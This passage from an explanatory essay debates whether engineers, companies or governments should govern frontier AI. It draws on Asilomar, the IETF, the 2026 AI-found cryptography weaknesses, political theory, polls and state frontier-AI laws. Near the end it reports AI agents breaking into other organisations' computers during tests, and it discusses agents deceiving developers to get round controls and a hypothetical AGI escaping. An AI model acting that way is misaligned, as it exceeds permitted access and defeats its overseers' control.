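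The best reply is that builders correct mistakes faster, even if they are no better at foreseeing them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days, which no legislature could have done. But a legislature can give a regulator the power to act quickly. In March 2019 the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. However, the authority had let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. It had earlier left much of the safety certification to Boeing's employees, on the grounds that they knew the aircraft best.

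### Builders can act at once

A government can order a company to fix a model, but the company's staff have to do the work. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. For example, whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it has tested them. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, though no law required it to.

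A company controls only its own systems, and a careless rival can take its customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded in September that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom".

Amodei replies that there is also a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and Amodei compares all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

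This is believable for easy practices such as publishing test results, because good researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. It is less believable for a six-week delay, which could hurt a rival far more than losing a few recruits would. Amodei also admits that the method works best for whichever company is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

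Amodei no longer relies on example alone. In the November essay, he asks Congress to legislate because, in a line VandeHei and Allen quote, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could absorb the costs and small firms could not. Sacks may be right about the costs, but builders can't bind every developer by controlling their own systems.

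### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists once stopped their own research because of a danger nobody had yet shown to exist. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses. One of them, SV40, causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg had considered putting its genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the idea aside after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In 1974, after a simpler technique had made such experiments possible for many laboratories, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

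In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to estimated risk, from little more than ordinary good practice for the safest experiments to sealed laboratories with filtered air for the most dangerous. Many experiments would also require biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists thought a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs, should not go ahead at all. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations. It relaxed them within a few years, as evidence grew that the risk was smaller than Berg had feared.

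The organisers chose the attendees, including some journalists and a few lawyers, whose warnings about lawsuits usefully alarmed the scientists. But nobody represented the technicians, who would probably have fallen ill first, or the people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

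Some of the people left out got a say in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted Harvard's riskier experiments with recombinant DNA and asked a board of local residents, including a nurse, to review them. After listening to scientists on both sides for months, the board reached much the same conclusion as the experts and recommended letting the work continue with slightly stricter safeguards than the national ones.

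Asilomar worked under conditions that AI mostly lacks. Nearly all the scientists depended on public grants, so a few funding agencies could enforce what they had agreed, whereas frontier AI developers raise their money privately. Little money was at stake in 1975, and Genentech, the first big company to use recombinant DNA, didn't exist until the following year. The pause lasted only seven months. Because the danger turned out to be small, nobody knows how the system would have coped with a serious accident. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach on newer questions, partly because so many scientists now worked for companies.

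AI researchers tried anyway in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute gathered them at the same conference centre. They adopted 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk signed the principles, and both have since competed to build the most capable models.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a precedent from software. Since 1986 its volunteers have written many of the standards that let computers exchange data. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a mailing list and argue. Participants are supposed to speak for themselves, although most have employers who pay for their time. In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark said that the engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Weeks earlier,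 many of them had rebelled against their own senior board for trying to choose the basis for the internet's next addressing system without them.

According to a guide that Pete Resnick wrote for the IETF in 2014, rough consensus depends on whether a group has properly considered every objection, not on how many people are on each side. The chair makes that judgement, and can find consensus even if an objector is still unhappy. Five objectors can prevent consensus among a hundred supporters if they have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. A group may also have consensus with only five people in favour and a hundred against, if the hundred have simply turned up to oppose the idea and have no new argument. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum, to gauge support without counting votes. "Running code" means that engineers trust a design more once somebody has built it and it works.

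Engineers using this method can resist powerful interests. Between 2014 and 2018 an IETF group redesigned TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. It removed an old way of exchanging keys, because a thief who stole a website's key could use it to decrypt years of recorded traffic. In 2016 a group representing large American banks asked to keep the old key exchange, which the banks used to inspect traffic inside their own data centres. The engineers debated compromises for more than a year, found no consensus for any of them, and published the standard without them.

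The banks had joined late, after the group had settled most of the design. Ordinary web users never took part, although the engineers protected their privacy anyway. Anyone can join an open mailing list, but the participants are mainly people who can understand the discussion and whose employers let them spend weeks on it. These people come disproportionately from large technology companies in rich countries.

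The IETF can't make anyone adopt its standards, but companies do because a device that can't communicate with other devices is nearly useless. AI safety rules have no such advantage, since an unsafe model connects to other software just as well as a safe one. Internet engineers can also usually repair a bad standard later, and they have often had plenty of time to do it. The IETF published a replacement for the internet's addressing system in 1995, and three decades later only about half of Google's users had it.

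Developers could still use the method when everyone gains from agreeing, for instance on how an AI agent should identify itself to a website. Deciding whether to stop training a model is much harder, because the company that ignores the agreement gains the most.

### Governments fail too

The NSA's record in cryptography gives some support to people who do not want to trust governments with AI. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards, approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers noticed the next year that whoever chose the generator's constants could hold a secret key for predicting its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done this on purpose, and NIST then withdrew the generator.

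Governments can also do lasting damage without meaning to. In the 1990s the United States restricted the strength of encryption that companies could export, so programmers built deliberately weak versions into their products. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using them.

Comparing governments at their worst with companies at their best would be unfair. Companies make bad mistakes too, and the public learned about the NSA's generator only through leaked documents, which can also come from a company. A stronger argument for governance by engineers is that a government's mistakes bind everyone and that it can imprison people who disobey. That is a good reason to restrict what officials may do to AI developers, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. But it supports dividing power among bodies that can block one another more than it supports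 giving power to the engineers.

### What accelerationists can accept

Effective accelerationists would accept only part of this case. They agree that governments fail and that law is slow, but their argument against central planners, which resembles Hayek's, also applies to engineers. Marc Andreessen's complaint about unelected experts would apply to a council of AI scientists as much as to a ministry.

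Accelerationists also don't want builders to have much control over what happens to their models. They tend to prefer that developers publish models openly, but a developer that does so can no longer act at once to control how its model is used. Accelerationists would probably like the IETF, which has no single ruler. But they would call Berg's pause on some recombinant DNA experiments "decel", because they want builders to be free, and governing includes stopping other builders.

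### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with discoveries that could make the internet less secure. Anthropic's unreleased models found a new way to attack lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the NIST standards meant to protect data from quantum computers. The company showed the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. By then, there were rumours online that AI had broken encryption, and researchers had set up a Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such claims, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026).

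The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) was reassuring about the present. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and against the current standards it takes vastly more computation than older attacks. It matters because the computation it needs grows much more slowly as the keys get longer. To use invented formulas with roughly the right shape, suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps against a key of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). When n is 512, the old attack takes about 2^154 steps and the new one 2^729, so the new one is useless. When n is 8,192, the old attack takes about 2^2,458 and the new one 2^2,197, so the new one is faster, though still far too slow to use. The group advised everyone to keep adopting the new standards, at the highest security level they could manage.

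Unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The companies told the government, and on 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), nobody has said publicly which systems are affected or how badly. Without those details, people online predicted that banks would be vulnerable within weeks. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

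By then the companies had apparently stopped looking for more. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers not to use its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. In The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused such research because the NSA asked them to. One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. The sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what customers can do, and a right to see important findings first. VandeHei also reported the request but was unsure whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according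 to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. That is an odd argument for the two companies to endorse if they had just slowed their own research. They may have complied without agreeing, but the next day Altman said on a podcast from Andreessen's firm that the government had "correctly"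 decided that it gets to make this kind of decision.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes between disclosing discoveries carefully and slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser supports telling the government first and giving people time to fix their systems. But cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and neither national borders nor a few laboratories can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but most cryptographers share this belief in scrutiny.

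The argument is strongest for research whose results reach defenders. If a company finds a flaw and keeps it secret, few people can check the work, and a thief or a spy might steal the details. A weakness can cause harm that an upgrade won't repair, because someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago can read them once the old encryption fails. So a short pause might make sense while important systems are being replaced.

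How long a pause could help depends on how far behind everyone else is. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes investor Nic Carter, who expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz thinks twelve months is closer. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, so either estimate might give them roughly enough time. A hospital with fifteen-year-old equipment would probably need longer. The companies' general models also keep improving during the pause, so whoever resumes the research, or steals a model, could find several weaknesses at once. Mowshowitz still supports letting the government decide because he thinks it is best equipped to do so.

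The case supports the premise about competence, but the premise applies to more than AI companies. Their models found the weaknesses, academic cryptographers worked out what the lattice attack meant, and the NSA could give the country instructions. None of these groups could have done the whole job alone. A senator who had read only that AI had found a faster attack on the new standards might reasonably have told people to stop using them, which would have been a mistake.

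It also supports the premise about control, since the companies could restrict access and retrain their models without waiting for anyone. But it weakens the argument that law is too slow. If Reuters is right, the government got three of the world's leading developers to stop a line of research within months, without a statute. It moved quickly partly because it worked in secret, so nobody could vote on the request or challenge it in court.

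The evidence on government failure is mixed. The NSA warned the public sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. But an agency that breaks codes has a conflict of interest if it sees every weakness first, because a weakness is most useful to its spies while nobody else knows about it. The NSA once used a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone had stolen the tool. Hackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

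The handling of the lattice findings followed the best practices of past technical communities. Outside experts had two weeks to examine the results, then published a judgement that anyone could check. The 2026 pause is much less like Asilomar. Berg's letter publicly listed which experiments to put off and why, and the conference that ended that earlier pause published its reasons. Nobody outside a few companies and agencies knows exactly what research has stopped in 2026, or what would have to happen before it starts again.

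## The case against letting technical communities govern AI

Critics of technical self-government think it is wrong for technical communities to make decisions that affect the public without its knowledge, even if those decisions are right. When the AI companies and the NSA stopped looking for flaws in encryption, their decision affected everyone who banks online, but hardly any of those people knew it was being made. Critics also doubt that builders would keep deciding well, because builders expect different things from AI than the public does and make money from selling it. Some go further and see the quarrel between accelerationists and safety advocates as a dispute within a small group whose members agree that people like them should be in charge.

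### Being right and being in charge

The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought democracy's most serious rival was guardianship, the idea, defended by Plato, that a specially qualified minority should rule. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that the United States had already adopted guardianship for nuclear strategy, because a few officials and strategists decided how the country might fight a nuclear war, although Americans had never chosen to delegate that decision.

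Dahl made a general case against rule by guardians in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would have to know what is good for the people they rule, sincerely want to bring it about, and know how to do it. AI engineers can claim to know how, at least for part of the problem. Dahl doubted that anybody knows what is good for a whole society in the way a chemist knows chemistry.

People who want experts to rule often compare them to doctors, but a patient can get a second opinion, refuse the operation or find another doctor. Dahl did not object to delegating decisions on those terms. People ruled by guardians have given up the final say, so they have to hope that their guardians stay honest and that somebody can remove any who don't.

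In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at recognising them. But he argues that this doesn't entitle those people to give everyone else orders: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a dietitian at a dinner party may know what each guest ought to eat, but that doesn't give her the right to stop them eating something else.

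Estlund argues that a claim to rule must rest on reasons that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An exam like the one Jason Brennan suggests wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because the people who passed might share biases that the examiners hadn't noticed. AI researchers are an obvious example of a group that might share biases, since so many of them are young and highly paid and live in a few expensive cities.

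This objection holds even if engineers decide well. Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to steer teenagers away from extreme diets, doctors approve, and fewer teenagers fall ill. Parents still depend on the goodwill of staff they didn't choose. Those who disagree with the rule have nobody to appeal to, and those who like it can't rely on it because the staff could drop it next month.

Estlund's book also contains an example that supports the engineers. After a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to save the injured orders an unhurt passenger to do as she says. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but Estlund thinks her orders are binding because refusing would be wrong. If a badly aligned AGI were about to escape, the researchers who noticed first could say they were in the attendant's position. They would then have a good case for shutting down a training run, whatever their managers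 thought. But the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, whereas AI companies expect to go on making these decisions for years, and they are building the systems that could cause the emergency.

Estlund does care about results, and thinks a democracy has to make better decisions than random choice would. But his argument gives no way to decide how much safety to give up in exchange for a vote. If elected governments were much more likely than engineers to let an AI kill everyone, many people would reasonably put up with rulers they hadn't chosen. So it matters a great deal whether the engineers' judgement is better, and whether it is judgement about facts at all.

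### How much risk is too much?

Suppose a new model would save 100,000 lives next year by speeding up medical research, and every engineer agrees it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. Releasing it would cause 80,000 deaths on average, fewer than it would prevent, so someone who only counts expected deaths would release it. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths would wait. Someone who also counts a hundred trillion people who might live in the future would put the average loss at about a billion lives and strongly oppose releasing it. A patient with a disease the model might cure could accept far worse odds.

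All these people agree on the facts, so more testing wouldn't settle their disagreement. An engineer can tell them how large the risk is, if anyone can, but has no special skill in deciding whether it is worth taking.

AI staff do differ from the public, though the best evidence concerns what they expect rather than what they value. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to US adults and to Anthropic's own employees in August:

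| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of their job | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

Some of the survey's details come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026; roughly, "A study of the gap in expectations for AI progress by 2030"). The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel that people join voluntarily, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Half of the public sample got questions about 2030, and the other half got the same questions about 2027. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Employees didn't have that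 option but could skip a question. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults again in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

These choices may have changed the numbers a little, but they can't explain a gap of around 50 points. Self-selection probably explains some of it, since few people who expect little from AI go to work for Anthropic. But the employees also use the best models every day and may be right. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The disagreement seems to be much more about how fast AI will improve than about values.

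Expectations about AI still affect what each group would choose. An employee who expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries within four years will think a year's delay will lead to many deaths, and may also think a careless release could be catastrophic. Someone who expects a slightly better search engine will worry about neither, but may object to a higher electricity bill.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. But 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Many of the experts worked at universities, so their views may not represent those of staff at AI companies.

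### What the public says it wants

The largest recent poll on who should govern AI comes from an AI company, Anthropic (2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for it in November and December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in June 2026. Overall, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Every state had a majority in favour.

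Someone who only wanted the government to pay for AI research could have agreed that it should be "involved." Of the eight specific areas people were asked about, privacy and child safety were the only two where most wanted more than a minimal government role. People who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did, but 74% of them also wanted the government involved.

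Only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. But the federal government and international bodies got just 20% each, and state and local governments got 19%. Independent experts did far better, with 43%.

These figures are worse for AI companies than for engineers. Many Americans seem willing to let people with technical knowledge decide, provided those people don't work for the companies they are judging. But few people trust Congress either, and a critic who says the public wants Congress to make these decisions instead of Sam Altman has to explain why.

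Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports a survey of more than 1,600 Americans, taken while Anthropic and the government were fighting over the safety of a new model. Twice as many trusted the government to judge a model's safety as trusted Anthropic. The government's lead was much smaller in the YouGov survey, perhaps because YouGov asked about AI in general and named no company. People may also find it easier to imagine an official inspecting a product than running an industry.

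The polls agree more on party politics. An analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which published a poll in May 2026, told reporters that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The public was also fairly gloomy about AI in October. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that feelings about AI scored 42 out of 100 on an index based on more than 7,300 US adults. People expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

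A defender of AI developers could reply that the public worries about the wrong things. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of people feared that AI would take jobs, and more people mentioned crime, surveillance or terrorism than AI "going rogue". A government that followed these answers would do a lot about privacy and perhaps very little about alignment, which many researchers think is the larger danger. This is a serious problem, because voters can't ask for protection from something they haven't thought about.

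But governments routinely protect people from dangers that few voters think about, such as faults in aircraft engines, by employing experts who answer to elected politicians. And the public isn't making a technical mistake when it cares about jobs. Researchers who think extinction deserves more attention can try to persuade the public, and the polls from autumn 2026 suggest that they have had some success.

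### Judging your own product

Many of the people who decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release own many shares in the company that will sell it. A US federal judge who owns even one share in a company must step aside from any case to which that company is a party. Nobody has to show that the share would have affected the verdict, because that would be impossible to show.

Safety judgements can be uncertain enough for financial interests to affect them. Suppose a company won't release a model that has more than a 3% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, and its tests are consistent with anything from 1% to 5%. Staff who will be richer if the model comes out on time could lead the company to release it just by finding the lower estimates a little more convincing, without lying and perhaps without noticing their bias.

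Companies also choose the standards by which they judge themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses the company's progress towards its own charter under five headings, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic chose the headings, defined success and wrote the assessment. In the foreword, its president, Daniela Amodei, says the company has made significant progress, but adds, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and promises concrete proof.

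The assessment ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, which makes them more independent than the founders. But they elect most of the board, so they are partly judging their own choices.

Anthropic can fairly answer that it has asked for outside judges. Alongside the YouGov results, it mentioned its proposals for compulsory independent safety tests of frontier models and a government power to block or recall dangerous ones. Shareholders also sometimes say things that could lower the value of their shares, as Evan Hubinger did when he put the risk of extinction above 10%. And officials can have conflicts of interest too, as those at the NSA do.

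These are good reasons not to assume that company staff are lying, but weaker reasons to let them have the last word. As long as outside review is voluntary, a company can choose its reviewers, decide what to show them, and not invite back anyone whose conclusions it disliked.

### Is effective altruism independent?

Outside critics could do some of this checking, and many of the critics who understand AI best come from effective altruism. But in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead.

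Examples of close ties between AI companies and outside organizations are easy to find. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes his move from the largest funder associated with effective altruism to a job helping to design Claude's character and constitution. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The field is small, so someone who writes a harsh report about a company may be writing about former or future colleagues.

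Financial ties could matter more than friendships. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its share sale to bring the movement billions of dollars. If Torres is right, groups that campaign for strict AI laws will depend on donors whose wealth would fall if those laws hurt Anthropic. Some effective altruists see the same problem and have suggested that organisations doing sensitive AI policy work should refuse large gifts from people in the industry.

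Dario Amodei now denies any link to effective altruism, although he was a key figure in its early days, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). His denial doesn't change where his employees donate. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) provides better evidence against Williams. It describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, and the company would presumably face less open criticism if it controlled its critics. Still, people who quarrel with a company can also depend partly on donations from its shareholders.

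Abi Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, objects to judging the whole movement by its AI wing. Effective altruists have paid for mosquito nets and vitamin supplements that have saved about 340,000 lives, according to an estimate by one of their own charities. Olvera adds that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill us all. This is a good defence of the movement's character, but Williams's complaint is about its independence, and generous people can still be the wrong ones to audit a friend's company.

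Williams has a good case against relying on effective altruists as the main check on AI companies, though their arguments about AI may still be right despite their conflicts of interest. Humanists, however independent, would need help from people who can read the technical evidence, and many of those people already know someone at Anthropic.

### Do both camps believe in rule by the few?

Some critics think that effective accelerationists and safety advocates have more in common than either admits. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan calls AI executives humanity's "reluctant guardians". He argues that they warn of catastrophe from their own products to seem indispensable, and that they avoid democratic oversight by claiming a unique responsibility for preventing it. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Timnit Gebru (2022) blames effective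 altruists for a race to build harmful systems that they claim to be making safe.

Molly White complains in Citation Needed that both camps assume very powerful AGI is imminent, which she thinks distracts people from present harms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that superintelligence gets far too much attention. It also argues that optimists and pessimists alike fail to ask who is responsible for what AI does.

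White and AlgorithmWatch complain mainly about attention, and their complaints aren't charges of elitism. People can exaggerate how close AGI is and still want voters to decide what to do about it.

The Chinese legal scholar Zheng Ge makes the broader charge in an August 2026 interview, Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (roughly, "After $470 billion evaporates, America finally reveals its real motive for blocking Chinese AI"). According to the interview's introduction, accelerationism, effective altruism and the Dark Enlightenment (Nick Land's name for neoreaction) appear opposed but share the same origin. It says all three treat technology as a force that moves by itself and politics as an obstacle that slows it down. They regard the time that democratic discussion takes as something to get around, and would leave the decisions to a small elite. The introduction also calls them secular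 versions of a belief in the end of the world.

Zheng is equally critical of Amodei, whom he accuses of "selective deceleration". In July, Amodei had called for tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that train their models on a rival's output, and compulsory safety tests for all models before release. Zheng says these measures would burden almost entirely Chinese companies and open-weight models, and never Anthropic. He compares them to Britain's Red Flag Act, a nineteenth-century law that made someone walk in front of every motor vehicle. He thinks that law protected the carriage trade in the name of safety.

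The charge of elitism is plainly fair to neoreactionaries, who openly reject democracy.

This case is only partly fair to effective accelerationists. Their founders distrust central planners, including engineers. Zheng's own interview contains evidence in their favour. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, in July 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI called such models "inherently decelerationist", because cheap competition leaves leading laboratories with less money to invest. Ball was surprised that self-described accelerationists cheered for open models anyway, which they would not have done if they wanted a few laboratories to run the world.

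In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, former technology executive Mike Brock goes much further than Zheng and calls the movement's outlook fascist. But effective accelerationists want a weak state, not the all-powerful one fascists wanted. Brock's complaint that they call anyone who objects a "decel" is stronger. If every objection to a technology counts as opposition to progress, the public can never legitimately refuse one. Leaving AI to the market would also let a few large companies decide a great deal, whether or not accelerationists want that. Their richest supporters have tried to win elections and change federal law, which is inconsistent with avoiding politics.

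Safety advocates outside the companies have the best defence. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the construction of AGI, which would take the decision away from everyone technically able to build it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked governments to step in if laboratories wouldn't pause on their own. O'Sullivan's theory that warnings keep governments away also fits 2026 badly, since that September's warnings were followed by a presidential task force and a Senate draft that would let officials block unsafe models.

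Even some company employees have asked for outside help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,300 of them, including senior people from the main Western laboratories, signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. Zheng's term "selective deceleration" doesn't describe this very well. It is also unfair to one of Amodei's July proposals, compulsory tests for all models, because those tests would cover Claude. Zheng, like David Sacks, has a point about what such tests would cost small firms. He also judges Silicon Valley by a standard of democratic consultation that China's government doesn't meet, though that doesn't make his criticism wrong.

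People can ask a government to act without asking the public. O'Sullivan quotes Jason Matheny, a former director of an American intelligence research agency, as saying that effective altruists can "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions". Most voters never hear about such influence, although lobbyists for other causes also seek it.

The accusation best fits the safety advocates who work inside frontier companies. Many of them believe that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so careful people like themselves should build it. Dahl would have recognised this as a claim to guardianship. Unlike Plato's guardians, some of these advocates are asking for laws that would overrule them. Until legislators pass such laws, these employees and their managers will keep deciding how much risk everyone else takes.

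## Ways to put AI developers under democratic oversight

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models, and some companies have asked the public how their models should behave. Depending on the arrangement, people may only be able to learn what a company has decided, or they may also be able to object, or they may be able to change the decision, usually through officials they elect. People need to know about a decision before they can object to it, but publishing plans does not stop a company from governing in practice if it can still do as it likes.

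### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

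A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon such as a virus or a nerve agent, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The law therefore doesn't cover chatbots flattering people or replacing workers.

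In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores had co-written. But she thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 the state amended it to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else, so the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, though Congress could still override them.

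Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the state laws, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the European Commission's powers:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Strictest duties normally start above 10^25 |
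| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but officials can test models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

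In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that puts lives in immediate danger.

SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable, but the company writes those promises. If it decided to accept a 5% chance of disaster instead of 1%, it could change its framework, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers, journalists and legislators would then know and might object, but the law would not let them reverse the change.

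The public will learn less about accidents. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so people will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The state may also never hear about some worrying events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. An agent that deceives its developer to get round its controls can also count, but not every break-in involves such deception, so an escaped agent that only stole files might never appear in a report.

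Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An early version required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law doesn't require audits. Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis published by the California Legislature. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and Europe could fine the same company $300 million.

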